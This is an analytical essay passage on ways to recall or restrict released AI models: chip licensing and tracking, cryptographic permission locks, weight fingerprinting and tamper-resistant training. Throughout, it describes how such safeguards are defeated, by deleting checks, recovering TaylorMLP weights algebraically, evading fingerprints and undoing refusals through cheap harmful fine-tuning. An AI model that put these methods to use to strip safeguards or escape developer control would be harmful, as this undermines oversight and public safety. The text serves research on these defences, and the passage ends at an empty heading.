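Firmware updates could bring older chips into the scheme sooner, but owners have to install them. Petrie proposes making the update a condition of the warranty or of favourable treatment in later chip purchases. This might persuade a cloud company that buys chips every year, but someone who bought 16 second-hand GPUs to keep a withdrawn model running has no reason to install the update.

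People could also avoid controls built into NVIDIA's chips by using other hardware, such as Chinese processors, the Apple computers that can run Muse Spark Open, or the many personal computers that can run smaller models. Petrie and colleagues accept that restricting small-scale use is largely futile, because people who want a modest amount of unrestricted computing will almost always find it. They expect chip controls to govern only the work that needs the most computing. Some models will need that much when they first appear, but people will find ways to compress them, and cheaper hardware will become powerful enough to run them.

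Chip controls could still help with a recall in large data centres, where the owners are known companies that buy new hardware, install updates and have much to lose. The controls could make careless operators stop running a withdrawn model, and could prevent anyone from offering it to millions of customers. They would do little against a few determined people running it on a rack of old GPUs.

### The dispute over kill switches

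Chip controls also need buyers who will accept them. On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA over the H20, a chip the company had designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export rules. The regulator asked whether the H20 had backdoors (hidden means of outside access or control) and pointed to calls in Washington for location tracking in advanced chips. A few days later, NVIDIA said publicly that its GPUs had no backdoors or kill switches and should not have any. It argued that a built-in switch would give hackers and hostile states something to exploit and would damage trust in American technology.

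The security argument is worth considering even though NVIDIA had an obvious commercial interest in reassuring Chinese customers. It applies most directly to a hidden command that turns a chip off. Offline licensing has no such command, and a thief who stole the regulator's signing key could issue extra licences but could not cancel those already on the chips. An attack that kept the licensing service down would be more serious. Leases have the same weakness, but with chip licensing the attack would stop chips in hospitals and power companies as well as in AI laboratories.

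The more basic problem for foreign buyers is that another government could decide whether their computers work. The US order of June 2026 affected only one company's newest models, whereas refusing chip licences could stop everything in a data centre. Buyers who fear this may choose chips from makers outside the scheme, which would reduce the share of the world's chips that a recall could reach.

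To address these fears, the flexHEG proposal calls for a design that is open to inspection and suggests that several states should have to approve any change to the rules. Owners could also keep a basic set of permitted uses that no authority could remove. These protections would make the system more acceptable abroad, but they would also slow a recall, because the states would first have to agree that a model was dangerous enough to stop.

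### The US Chip Security Act

The United States is closer to requiring chips that report their location than to requiring chips that can be switched off. Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to prevent smuggling of advanced AI chips to China. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. Within a year of the law taking effect, exported chips would need a "chip security mechanism" that helps show whether someone has illegally diverted them. This could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and periodic inspections of the buyer's site would count. The quoted clauses do not require a way to shut the chip down.

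The most demanding option is a chip that answers signals from servers at known locations. Its reply time gives an upper limit on its distance from a server, and reply times from several servers can be combined to estimate its location. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said NVIDIA's representatives had told him privately that the company could track its chips. They put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to requests to confirm his account.

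Tracking would not recall a model, because a chip's location does not reveal which weights it is running. But tracking could become part of an off-switch. Petrie and colleagues describe chips that restrict themselves when they cannot prove they are in a permitted place. Whoever ran the servers could then disable a particular chip by not responding to it. Buyers who distrust the United States therefore have some reason to worry about tracking, even if the current bill gives no one the power to shut chips down.

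China's government objected in July 2026 when American legislators moved to add the Act and two other chip measures to the annual defence bill, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026). Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the three measures on 3 December. His was the last approval needed to attach them to the bill, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). On 8 December, a senior House Republican released the text of the defence bill, which included new limits on China's access to AI chips. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reported that the House could vote on the bill that week.

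If the Act becomes law in December 2026 on the committee's timetable, the first mechanisms will be due by December 2027. The Commerce Department would have until the end of 2028 to assess stronger ones, and up to two more years to require them if it chose to.

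## Building permission checks into the weights

Chip controls do not affect a model that runs on hardware outside the scheme. A permission check built into the model itself would apply on any hardware. Anyone could download the model and run it on their own machine, but it would work well only with the owner's current permission. To recall the model, the owner would stop giving permission.

Cheng, Contente and colleagues (2024) set out this idea most fully in *OML*. The name stands for open-access, monetizable and loyal. A "loyal" model gives good answers only to requests its owner has already approved. The work began as a white paper for Sentient, a start-up that combines AI with cryptocurrency, and is as much about charging for a model as controlling it.

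### A permission for every prompt

An ordinary model M takes an input x and returns an answer M(x). The OML version, M_oml, also needs a permission token made for that particular input.

1. The user's computer turns the input into a short code, h(x). This can be a cryptographic commitment, which fixes the input without revealing it.
2. The user sends h(x) to the owner, who decides whether to approve the request.
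3. If the owner approves, it computes the token p_x = σ(h(x), k_own) and sends it back. Here k_own is the owner's secret key, and σ is the procedure that makes tokens, such as a digital signature.
4. The user runs the model on x and p_x together.

Cheng and colleagues list four guarantees that an ideal scheme would provide. In the formulas, d measures how much two answers differ, and T is the computing time.

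- Authorisation: users get a token only if the owner approves their request.
- Fidelity: with a valid token, the answer is almost the same as the original model's, so d(M_oml(x, p_x), M(x)) ≤ ε_utility.
- Protection: with any invalid token p, the answer is clearly worse, so d(M_oml(x, p), M(x)) > ε_robust, where ε_robust is larger than ε_utility.
- Low overhead: the check adds little work, so T(M_oml) ≤ (1 + ε_overhead) × T(M).

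A scheme that kept all four promises would allow faster recall than any lease. Once the owner stopped signing, the next new prompt would get a bad answer. Old tokens would still work, but only for prompts the holder had already asked. The protection promise needs a strict value of ε_robust, though, because a slightly worse answer about how to attack a power grid could still help an attacker.

The guarantees also have to hold against someone who can read and edit the whole file. That person might forge tokens or extract a copy of the model that works without them. Digital signatures already make forgery extremely hard, so most of the difficulty is in preventing extraction.

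### Why a simple check fails

The obvious design puts a signature check in front of the model:

M_oml(x, p) = M(x) if p is a valid signature on h(x), and no answer otherwise.

A holder can open the program, find the permission check and delete it. The original weights are in the same file, so the model then works without permission for anyone. The check would be much safer inside an enclave, but nothing protects it in a published file with readable weights.

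Designers try to build the check into the model's own arithmetic. Many networks contain units that compute max(z, 0), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Cheng and colleagues suggest changing this to max(z, 1 − v), where v is 1 if the permission token is valid and 0 if it isn't. A valid token leaves the calculation unchanged. Without one, every such unit outputs at least 1, and the errors spread through the network. But someone with a copy of the model who works out what v does can set it to 1 everywhere.

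To make v harder to find, the owner can obfuscate the program by renaming its parts, adding false branches and releasing only compiled code. This takes few resources and is possible today, but Cheng and colleagues concede that a dedicated team will eventually break the obfuscation. Whoever removes the check can then publish the weights without it.

### Three theorems about what is possible

Cheng and colleagues prove that no OML scheme is perfectly secure against an adversary with unlimited computing power and unlimited authorised queries. If the number of possible inputs is finite, the adversary can request a token for each one and record the model's answers in a table, which can then be used in place of the model without permission. If the number is infinite, the adversary can train a copy whose average error approaches zero as it learns from more answers.

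No developer can therefore promise that a recall will be absolutely secure. The table would be too large to be a practical danger, since a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^40 different ten-word prompts. Real attackers have limited resources, so a scheme might still be secure against them.

Under the second theorem, an OML scheme that resists both forgery and extraction exists if indistinguishability obfuscation exists for the model's class of programs and nobody can forge the owner's signatures. An indistinguishability obfuscator, or iO, scrambles a program without changing what it does. If two programs are the same size and give the same output for every input, nobody can feasibly tell which one a scrambled version came from.

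The owner would write a program C that returns M(x) for a valid token and noise for an invalid one, and publish only the scrambled version, iO(C). Forging a valid token would mean forging a signature, so that half of the proof is straightforward. The argument that the model can't be extracted from iO(C) is looser. It assumes that there is an equivalent program in which the check and the model are already inseparable. A method for separating them in iO(C) would then have to work on the scrambled version of that program too.

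If this worked in practice, an owner could recall a model from a hostile holder's own computer without any special chip. However, Suegami, Bottazzi and Park (2025) write in *Diamond iO* that iO "remains far from practical". They estimate that their method makes one step of the process at least 2^118 times faster than before, but another step still accounts for most of the computation, and the method's security depends partly on a new mathematical assumption. The 2026 roadmap for Suegami's project, PSE's *Machina iO*, sets a goal of obfuscating programs with at least 64 bits of input, or about eight characters of text. These programs would be far simpler than a language model.

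The third theorem concerns how many authorised answers a copier needs. Suppose an adversary collects N answers to randomly chosen inputs and finds the model that fits them best. With probability at least 1 − δ, the copy's average squared error is no more than ε if

N ≥ C × (d + log(1/δ)) / ε².

C is an unspecified constant, and d is now the pseudo-dimension, a measure of how many different patterns this type of model can fit. Halving the permitted error quadruples the number of answers needed. To prevent copying to that accuracy, the owner has to keep N below a limit of the same form, which means rationing answers even during normal use.

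Staying under the limit may not prevent copying, because the theorem gives a number of answers that is enough to copy the model, and fewer may also be enough. If d were 10 billion and ε were 0.1, the formula would give about a trillion answers, multiplied by the unknown constant. For comparison, the largest distillation campaign that Anthropic reported in 2026 collected 151 million exchanges. A rival that starts with a capable model and wants only the other model's coding skill may need far fewer answers than the formula gives. Customers can also pool their answers, so a limit on each account doesn't limit the total. As with a hosted model, a recall would not affect a copy trained on those answers.

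### Computing on encrypted weights

Another proposal uses fully homomorphic encryption, which allows a computer to do arithmetic on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The owner publishes encrypted weights, and the user runs the model on an encrypted prompt and gets an encrypted answer. Only the owner can decrypt the answer, and does so only if the request has a valid token. To recall the model, the owner stops decrypting answers.

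Cheng and colleagues put the slowdown at 1,000 to 100,000 times and consider the method infeasible for full-scale language models. Newer systems are faster but still slow. In *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026), Llama-3-8B took 156.7 seconds on one A100 GPU to process a 128-token prompt, before producing any of its answer. On eight H100s, it took 25.3 seconds. Without encryption, an A100 should need a few hundredths of a second, so the slowdown is several thousandfold.

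OML would be slower still. You et al. encrypted only the prompt, to protect the user's data. OML would also have to encrypt the weights, and multiplying two encrypted numbers takes an extra, computationally heavy step. *Cachemir* (2026) extends encrypted computing to generating text, but its largest test model was also Llama-3-8B, and Llama 3.1 405B is about 50 times as big.

The owner would also have to check what it was decrypting. A holder, who has the encrypted weights, could submit a block of them in place of the model's answer. In *Cachemir*, one encrypted block can hold 32,768 numbers, so a holder could get 8 billion weights decrypted in about 245,000 requests. Cheng and colleagues treat proof that the user ran the model properly as optional, but a recall would depend on that proof.

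Protecting only a small, essential part of the model and publishing the rest would take fewer resources. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) does this by keeping a small set of highly influential weights in an enclave, where they act as the key, but leaves large language models to future work. Anyone without the key can try to train a replacement for the missing part. A well-chosen set of weights should at least be much harder to replace than the code Microsoft withheld from DialoGPT.

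### TaylorMLP and its break

*Taylor Unswift* (Wang, Chuang and colleagues, 2024) proposed TaylorMLP, a scheme that needs neither special hardware nor encryption. It replaces some of a model's weights with the terms of a Taylor series, a sum that approximates a curve from its slope, the change in its slope and so on at one point. The transformed model gives almost the same answers but runs about four to eight times slower, because it has to calculate all the terms. A user can test it on private data and then apply to the developer for the original weights. The slowdown is meant to discourage large-scale use without approval.

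For a weight w, the developer publishes several numbers of the form

θ_n = w × f_n(s) / n!

where f_n is the nth derivative of a known function and s is a hidden value. Wang and colleagues claimed that nobody could feasibly reconstruct the weights from these numbers.

Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) did so in *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes*. They took two published numbers for the same weight and divided one by the other:

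(m! × θ_m) / (n! × θ_n) = f_m(s) / f_n(s).

The weight w cancels out, leaving s as the only unknown. A computer can solve for s and then substitute it into the first formula to find w. On six models with up to 13 billion weights, this method recovered between 99.76% and 100% of the protected weights to within 1% of their true values. The largest model took less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor, at an estimated cost of 22 cents.

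Yang and colleagues point out that a developer who has released a model in this form cannot easily move it to another scheme, so a flaw in the lock permanently affects every published copy. They therefore want designers to define exactly what an attacker must be unable to do, prove from established assumptions that the scheme prevents it, and have others try to break the scheme before release.

TaylorMLP would have been of little use for a recall even if nobody had broken it, because approved users receive the ordinary weights and everyone else keeps a slow copy that works indefinitely.

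### Networks that need a secret key

Other researchers train a model to hide some of its abilities until it receives a key. The simplest version is a password-locked model, which performs well only if a secret phrase appears in the prompt. But the hidden ability is still in the weights, and *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which fine-tuning on a few worked examples restored it.

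Khan (2025), in *Key-Conditioned Orthonormal Transform Gating (K-OTG)*, adds a step that scrambles the model's internal state just before it chooses each word, unless the user has the right key. Without the key, the output of models with 1 to 3 billion weights became useless. But separate code that runs alongside the model does the scrambling, so someone who holds the weights could leave it out by using other software, as with the simple signature check. The only remaining protection would be the model's training to block prompts without a key. He, Duddu and Asokan (2025), in *Locket*, report that attacks on their feature lock succeeded less than 5% of the time, but they designed it for chatbots whose users never receive the weights.

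El Feghali and colleagues' own design, from June 2026, controls access through the arrangement of the weights. The key is a list of swaps between parts of the network in different layers, affecting about 5% of the weights. The file works as an ordinary public model until someone applies the swaps, which turn the same weights into a second model with extra abilities. The developer has to train both arrangements together from the start, because rearranging an existing model would ruin it. This can add as little as 5% to the computation needed for the initial training.

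The researchers tested the design on models with 180 million and 650 million weights. In one test, the smaller model learned 400 invented biographies. It recalled all of them with the key and none without it. They then fine-tuned the public version on half of the biographies, and it still recalled none of the others. Applying part of the key had almost no effect until they applied more than 90% of it.

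These results are better than those for password locks, but the test favors the lock because knowing one invented person's salary gives no clue to another's. Practice at finding some software vulnerabilities does help a model find others, so an attacker could teach the public model such a skill without discovering the key. El Feghali and colleagues offer no cryptographic proof, and they acknowledge that they have not tested more sophisticated attacks or large models.

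This kind of key also never expires. For the 650-million-weight model, the key is about 13 kilobytes, so a user could paste it into a forum post, and it would then unlock every copy of that model file. The developer can refuse the key to new applicants but can't take it back from anyone who has it. The design might let a developer publish most of a model while restricting a dangerous part to a few trusted users, but it doesn't make either part recallable.

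### Fingerprints and financial penalties

Cheng and colleagues' practical version, OML 1.0, is designed to detect unauthorised use after it happens rather than prevent it. Before release, the developer trains the model to give secret answers to secret questions. These question-and-answer pairs are known as fingerprints. A company that wants to offer the model to the public signs a licence, deposits money as collateral and agrees to obtain permission for every query. Inspectors pose as customers and ask the secret questions. If the company's service gives the secret answer but there is no record of permission for that query, the company loses some of its deposit.

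If a company fails to report a share α of its queries, and inspectors ask n independent secret questions, its chance of escaping detection is

(1 − α)^n.

A company that hides 1% of its queries would have about a 1 in 23,000 chance of passing 1,000 tests. Inspectors can use each test question only once, because asking it reveals it to the company. Cheng and colleagues embedded about 1,000 fingerprints in a model with 7 billion weights while keeping its accuracy close to normal.

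This arrangement could help with one part of a recall, which is getting companies to stop offering the model publicly. After the owner withdraws permission, every query is unauthorised, so a single working fingerprint would expose a company that still offered the model. The company might stop to avoid losing its deposit.

But a dishonest company can try to hide the fingerprints. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) attacked ten recent fingerprinting schemes and defeated most of them completely while keeping the model useful. One weakness was that a model gives memorised answers with unusual confidence, so the company running it can detect and suppress them. Several of these researchers also worked on OML, which makes the result harder to dismiss as criticism from a rival. A newer scheme, described in *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt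 Injection* (2025), still identified nearly all the altered models when attackers knew only its general method, but attackers who had the secret prompts could evade it entirely.

In slides for a talk also titled *OML*, Cheng (2025) describes OML 1.0 as "without loyalty". He lists as limits that nobody will catch private use and that the owner cannot withdraw access from a company that already has the weights. He argues that high-risk uses need permission in advance because money cannot make up for the harm. An attacker who runs the model offline has no public service to test and probably no deposit to lose.

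### What remains of local use

Requiring permission for every prompt weakens the privacy and independence that people expect from a local model, even if the model runs on the user's own machine.

How much privacy the user keeps depends on what they send. If h(x) is a well-designed commitment, the owner cannot read the prompt but still learns who is using the model, when and how often. A burst of requests from a law firm's merger team could alone be revealing. If h(x) is a simpler fingerprint of the text, the owner could also calculate the fingerprints of likely prompts and look for a match. In OML 1.0, the company running the model sends the query itself to the auditing platform.

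Hiding the prompt also limits what the owner can control. An owner that sees only a commitment to the prompt can refuse a particular customer or stop the whole service, but cannot tell a request for a cake recipe from one for help with a cyberattack. To refuse only dangerous prompts, it would have to read them or require some proof of what they contain. A full recall doesn't need this, since the owner refuses everyone.

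The loss of independence is harder to avoid. Every new prompt needs a response from the owner, so a fault in the permission service would stop the model at once, while a machine with a 24-hour lease could keep running for hours. A ship without a connection could not use the model at all. A courier could not bring tokens in advance, because each works for only one prompt and nobody knows what the crew will ask. Users do keep a fixed version that the owner cannot quietly change, and the owner does not have to pay to run the model for them.

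Cheng suggests that smart contracts, programs that run on a blockchain under published rules, could prevent arbitrary refusals. The rules might require the owner to approve any customer who has paid and has not broken the licence. But the owner can recall a dangerous model only if the contract also has a clause allowing general withdrawal, and customers then depend again on whoever can invoke that clause.

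## Training weights to resist modification

Permission checks in a published file last only until somebody removes them, as do the refusals that a developer trains into a model. *Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) mentions a case in which fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents, undid its safety training.

A model's tamper resistance is the effort it takes to remove its safeguards by changing its weights or internal states. Several research groups have tried to increase this resistance before release, so that people could download a model freely but would struggle to adapt it for dangerous uses.

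Tamper resistance may reduce the need for a recall, though it does not make a model recallable. If users cannot remove a model's refusals, the developer has one less reason to recall it.

Tamper resistance does not remove the other reasons to recall a model. It protects only the safeguards that existed at release, so it will not help if the developer discovers after six months that the model gives wrong drug doses or contains a backdoor. It also will not help with a dangerous ability that nobody noticed before release, because the model would have no safeguard against it.

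Tamper resistance may hinder repairs. The developer can keep an unprotected copy and build version 1.1 from that. But a hospital that has fine-tuned version 1.0 on its own records would rather correct its derivative with brief additional training than start again from version 1.1, and tamper resistance may make that training less effective.

Researchers usually measure tamper resistance in training steps. At each step, a computer calculates the loss, a number that grows with the difference between the model's output on a batch of examples and the desired output. It then shifts the weights slightly to reduce the loss. The learning rate sets the size of the shift, so 500 steps at a high learning rate can change a model far more than 500 steps at a low one.

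### Rehearsing the attack

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) describes Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), which prepares a model for fine-tuning attacks by simulating them during training.

1. The developer gives the model an ordinary safeguard, which does not have to be tamper-resistant.
2. A simulated attacker fine-tunes a copy for 64 steps to bring back the dangerous knowledge.
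3. The developer measures how well the safeguard survived and estimates which change to the original weights would have helped it survive better.
4. The developer makes that change, along with another that protects the model's ordinary abilities, and repeats the cycle. The main experiments used 750 rounds.

In mathematical terms, TAR looks for weights θ that minimise

λ_TR × E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ_retain × L_retain(θ).

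E is the average over the simulated attacks, and L_TR penalises the model according to how poorly the safeguard works after an attack. L_retain penalises the model for doing worse on harmless text and for changing how it processes that text internally. The two λs set the balance between protection and usefulness.

The results depended heavily on the choice of L_TR. When Tamirisa and colleagues chose it to make the attacker's loss as large as possible, the model learned to make that loss rise sharply in the first few steps, but the attacker soon recovered. They had more success with an L_TR that rewards the attacked model for being uncertain about which word comes next, which eventually impeded the simulated attacker at every step.

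They then attacked a protected version of Llama 3 8B in up to 26 ways, usually for 500 steps. The scores below are the percentage of multiple-choice questions answered correctly, and guessing gives 25%. The questions on dangerous subjects test harmless knowledge closely related to weapons.

| Subject | Score without TAR | Score with TAR | Average score with TAR after attacks | General knowledge without TAR | General knowledge with TAR |
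|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 67.3% | 54.7% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 68.2% | 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 68.2% | 60.7% |

For comparison, a model with an earlier defence called RMU started at 31.2% in biosecurity and rose to 64.9% after the attacks.

TAR was much less successful at protecting refusals. After fine-tuning attacks, harmful test prompts worked on the TAR model 64% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model. An attacker can choose the kind of fine-tuning and the learning rate, and Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that TAR's protection was uneven against some kinds of fine-tuning and against learning rates outside the range simulated during training.

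### Making harmful training ruin the model

Wang and colleagues propose SEAM, a method that lets an attacker train the model but is meant to make that training ruin the model. It relies on gradients, the directions in which changing the weights would increase the loss fastest. Training moves the weights the opposite way.

Let g_a be the gradient for harmful examples and g_b the gradient for ordinary ones. SEAM adjusts the model before release to minimise

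L_sd = cos(g_a, g_b),

which is 1 when the two gradients point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Suppose an attacker then takes a small step of size η to reduce the harmful loss. The loss on ordinary tasks changes by about

−η × (g_a · g_b).

If the gradients are opposed, g_a · g_b is negative and the change is positive, so the model gets worse at ordinary tasks as it gets better at harmful ones.

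An attack that needed only a few steps might succeed before the damage built up. SEAM therefore also trains the model away from harmful answers, so that an attack needs more steps, and towards refusals, to keep it stable.

Wang and colleagues tested SEAM mainly on Llama 2 7B. The protected model averaged 50.8% on four standard tests, compared with 51.6% for the original. It remained harmless after weak attacks. The strongest of the main attacks, 250 training steps on 1,000 harmful examples, cut its average score to below 30%, which is close to guessing on some of the tests. None of the attacks tested produced a model that was both harmful and capable.

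Wang and colleagues also found that a collapsed model is extremely hard to restore. This gives limited protection, because the collapse affects only the copy that the attacker trained. The attacker loses that attempt but can start again from the original download with different settings. The researchers leave for later work how well SEAM would resist attacks designed to preserve a model's abilities, and whether it works on very large models.

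### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

TAR and SEAM start with a model that has already learned the dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent a model from learning it. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text, some with and some without documents on the biology most relevant to weapons.

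The filter has two stages. A word search looks for terms such as "pathogen" and passes any document that contains fewer than two of them. A small AI classifier, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, then checks the remaining documents. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model. A stricter version left out the classifier and removed every document the word search flagged, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.4% in a shorter final phase.

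The filtered models did no better than chance on one test of the missing knowledge, and O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss in unrelated subjects. They then fine-tuned the models on about 300 million tokens of scientific text about the missing topics. The models resisted this fine-tuning for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models with defences added after the main training.

The likely reason is that refusal training, like a password lock, leaves the knowledge in the weights, while an attacker has to teach a filtered model that knowledge. Doing so still takes much less training than building a model, since 300 million tokens is about 1/1,800 of the original training text.

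But a model can use information it has never learned if somebody puts it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about dangerous biology and gave the models a research summary containing the answer to each one, and the filtered models did well. Adding circuit breaking, a method that disrupts how a model internally processes harmful subjects, largely prevented this. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the summaries.

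How much this weakness matters is uncertain. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right document could simply read it. But an expert gets more out of a document than a novice does, and the same may be true of models. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) wrote that they knew of no direct test of this on large models.

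Casper and colleagues conclude from the research so far that filtering works when developers remove a whole field of science or engineering, but does not work well for narrow scientific topics or for simple tendencies such as toxic language. Hacking is a particularly difficult case because people who defend computers need much the same knowledge as people who attack them. Removing knowledge of how to attack power grids, for example, would also make the model worse at protecting them.

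### Slowing all further training

*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) develops spectral deformation, a method that makes a model very hard to train on anything but doesn't noticeably change its answers. The paper also proves how an attacker could overcome the method.

Each layer of a model stretches the numbers passing through it by different amounts in different directions. These amounts are the layer's singular values. Rosati and colleagues multiply the largest singular values in a few layers by a huge factor, then add layers that shrink the result by the same factor. The two changes cancel when someone uses the model. Even with a factor of one billion, the model's scores on standard tests changed by no more than about one percentage point.

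Training is affected because the loss now changes extremely sharply when the weights move. If L measures how sharp this curvature can be, the best learning rate for simple training is about 1/L. With a much higher rate, each step overshoots and the model falls apart. With a lower one, training needs more steps. Even for the fastest method of this general kind, the standard guarantee is that the loss will come within ε of its minimum after about

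√(2 × L × D² / ε)

steps, where D is the distance from the starting weights to the best ones. Making L 100 times as large multiplies this number by ten. There is also a practical limit, because many language models learn nothing at learning rates below about one millionth. Once L is well above a million, no workable rate remains.

In tests on Llama 3.1 8B, a factor of one million made training break down within about ten steps at every learning rate tried. Changing ten layers to prepare a model with 20 billion weights took less than 15 seconds.

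The proof of the method's limits assumes an attacker who understands what the developer has done. If the largest singular value is M, this attacker can reduce it to M^(1/k) by making the model up to about k times as large. For example, doubling the model's size reduces a value of one million to 1,000. If the developer squares the starting value to one trillion, the attacker needs a model four times the original size to get back to 1,000, which is only twice the size needed before.

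Rosati and colleagues argue that the same limit applies to any defence that works by slowing harmful training. They therefore distinguish preventing accidental misuse, where slowing training can help, from securing a model against a motivated attacker. In a recall, the method might stop a careless holder but not a hostile one who knows how it works.

### What outside tests found

Developers of defences often report that their models resist training on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. According to Casper and colleagues, when other researchers attack the same kinds of defence, the best hold up for only several hundred training steps.

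Some of this gap comes from the units. A step usually processes a batch of examples, so with batches of 16, a model that resists 10,000 examples has resisted 625 steps. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) repeats the comparison but gives both figures in steps, which makes the gap look larger. Comparing two claims requires knowing the batch size as well as the number of steps.

TAR's resistance also depends on the attacker's learning rate. Rosati and colleagues attacked a TAR model at five learning rates. At the lowest, the protection lasted for all 510 steps. At the other four, the model's score on the dangerous biology questions passed 60% after an average of 66 to 126 steps. An unprotected model needed 10 to 30 steps at those rates, so TAR made the attack three to seven times as long but fell far short of preventing it.

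They also retested the strictly filtered model from *Deep Ignorance*. It stayed below 60% for 510 steps at one learning rate but passed that mark after about 126 steps at a higher one. This is hard to reconcile with the 10,000 steps reported in *Deep Ignorance*. Scoring may explain part of the difference. *Deep Ignorance* found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the full set of questions, and so excluded questions that models could answer from the answer choices alone. On the full set, a model can gain points by getting better at multiple-choice tests without learning much biology. It would be unwise to rely on the higher figure until someone runs both tests under the same conditions.

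*TamperBench* is the broadest comparison so far of models under the same conditions. Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights, including five versions of one Llama model with added defences. They used nine kinds of tampering. Two were ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data, and the other seven aimed to make the model harmful. For each model and kind of tampering, they ran 40 trials with different settings and kept the most harmful result.

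The researchers scored harmfulness from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied with dangerous requests and how specific and convincing its answers were. They counted a trial only if the model lost no more than 10% of its score on a test of general ability. Without this limit, an attack could appear to succeed by producing a model that complies with every request but has lost its useful knowledge. One model's accuracy fell from 59% to 18% when the researchers removed the limit.

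Every model reached a worst-case harmfulness score above 0.74. Undefended models with 7 to 8 billion weights scored between 0.86 and 0.90. The TAR version of Llama 3 8B scored 0.12 lower than the undefended one, but it was already much less capable before any attack. Larger models were no more resistant in preliminary tests, where one with 32 billion weights scored 0.88 and one with 70 billion scored 0.93.

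Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences to three models, and none withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. They then tuned two of the defences against a much weaker attack, limited to 64 steps and 2% harmful data. On one model, this reduced harmfulness after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Against a full-strength attack, every tuned version still scored at least 0.82 for harmfulness. These defences may therefore help when an honest user's training data contains some harmful material, but they do little against someone trying to remove them. *TamperBench* covers defences meant to preserve refusals and does not test data filtering.

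An attacker may not need to train the model. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) showed that simple, training-free methods raised the success rate of harmful requests against TAR and SEAM models from mostly below 10% to between 16% and 96%.

*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) presents PATCHER, which simulates attacks during training, as TAR does, but uses each simulated attack for several rounds of defence. This saves enough computing to simulate much longer attacks. On three benchmarks, PATCHER reduced the success of attacks by 53% to 68% compared with the next-best method. But in the main tests, on a small model with 1.5 billion weights, harmful requests still succeeded 16% to 71% of the time after fine-tuning. In those tests, TAR did worse than ordinary safety training.

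Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, had already cautioned against relying too heavily on current versions of such methods. A developer who claims that a model is tamper-resistant should be able to show that outsiders have attacked it using a wide range of settings. Such evidence is uncommon, and Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it against harmful fine-tuning before release.

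### Whether a higher cost is enough

Supporters of tamper resistance can accept most of these results. Casper and colleagues say that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, and that defences can at best make this sufficiently burdensome. Locks and passwords also work by making it harder to get in, and many people who would misuse a model have little skill or patience.

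Tamirisa and colleagues also note that developers have a legal duty to take reasonable care to prevent foreseeable harm. Publishing a model that anyone can easily turn to dangerous uses might breach that duty, and a defence that stops casual attempts would be some evidence of care.

Whether the argument holds depends on how high the cost is and how many people have to pay it. The cost is currently low. According to Casper and colleagues, even an attack that takes thousands of steps may need only minutes and tens of dollars. O'Brien and colleagues' longest attacks took about 17 hours on two H200 GPUs, or about $100 at an assumed rental price of $3 per GPU per hour. The forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* adds that an attacker may have another AI model to help with the engineering, which would also reduce the skill required.

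Only one person has to pay to remove a model's safeguards. That person can publish the altered model, and everyone else can download it for free, as people already do with thousands of altered text models. A defence that stops nearly everyone can therefore still fail, as a recall can.

The attacker's need for suitable training data is probably the best hope for making modification harder. To restore what a filter has removed, an attacker must find relevant material and may need enough expertise to recognise it, whereas restoring a refusing model's willingness to answer takes only a few examples of compliance. But Casper and colleagues consider it unclear whether finding the data would be a serious obstacle.

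The case for tamper resistance is stronger when users intend no harm. Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals, and in Hossain and colleagues' tests it made models more harmful with little loss of ability. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on general encyclopedia text, circuit breaking rapidly stopped working, but the filtered models showed no gain in knowledge of dangerous biology. A bank that fine-tunes a filtered model on its own documents is therefore unlikely to make it more dangerous by mistake.

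### What ordinary users give up

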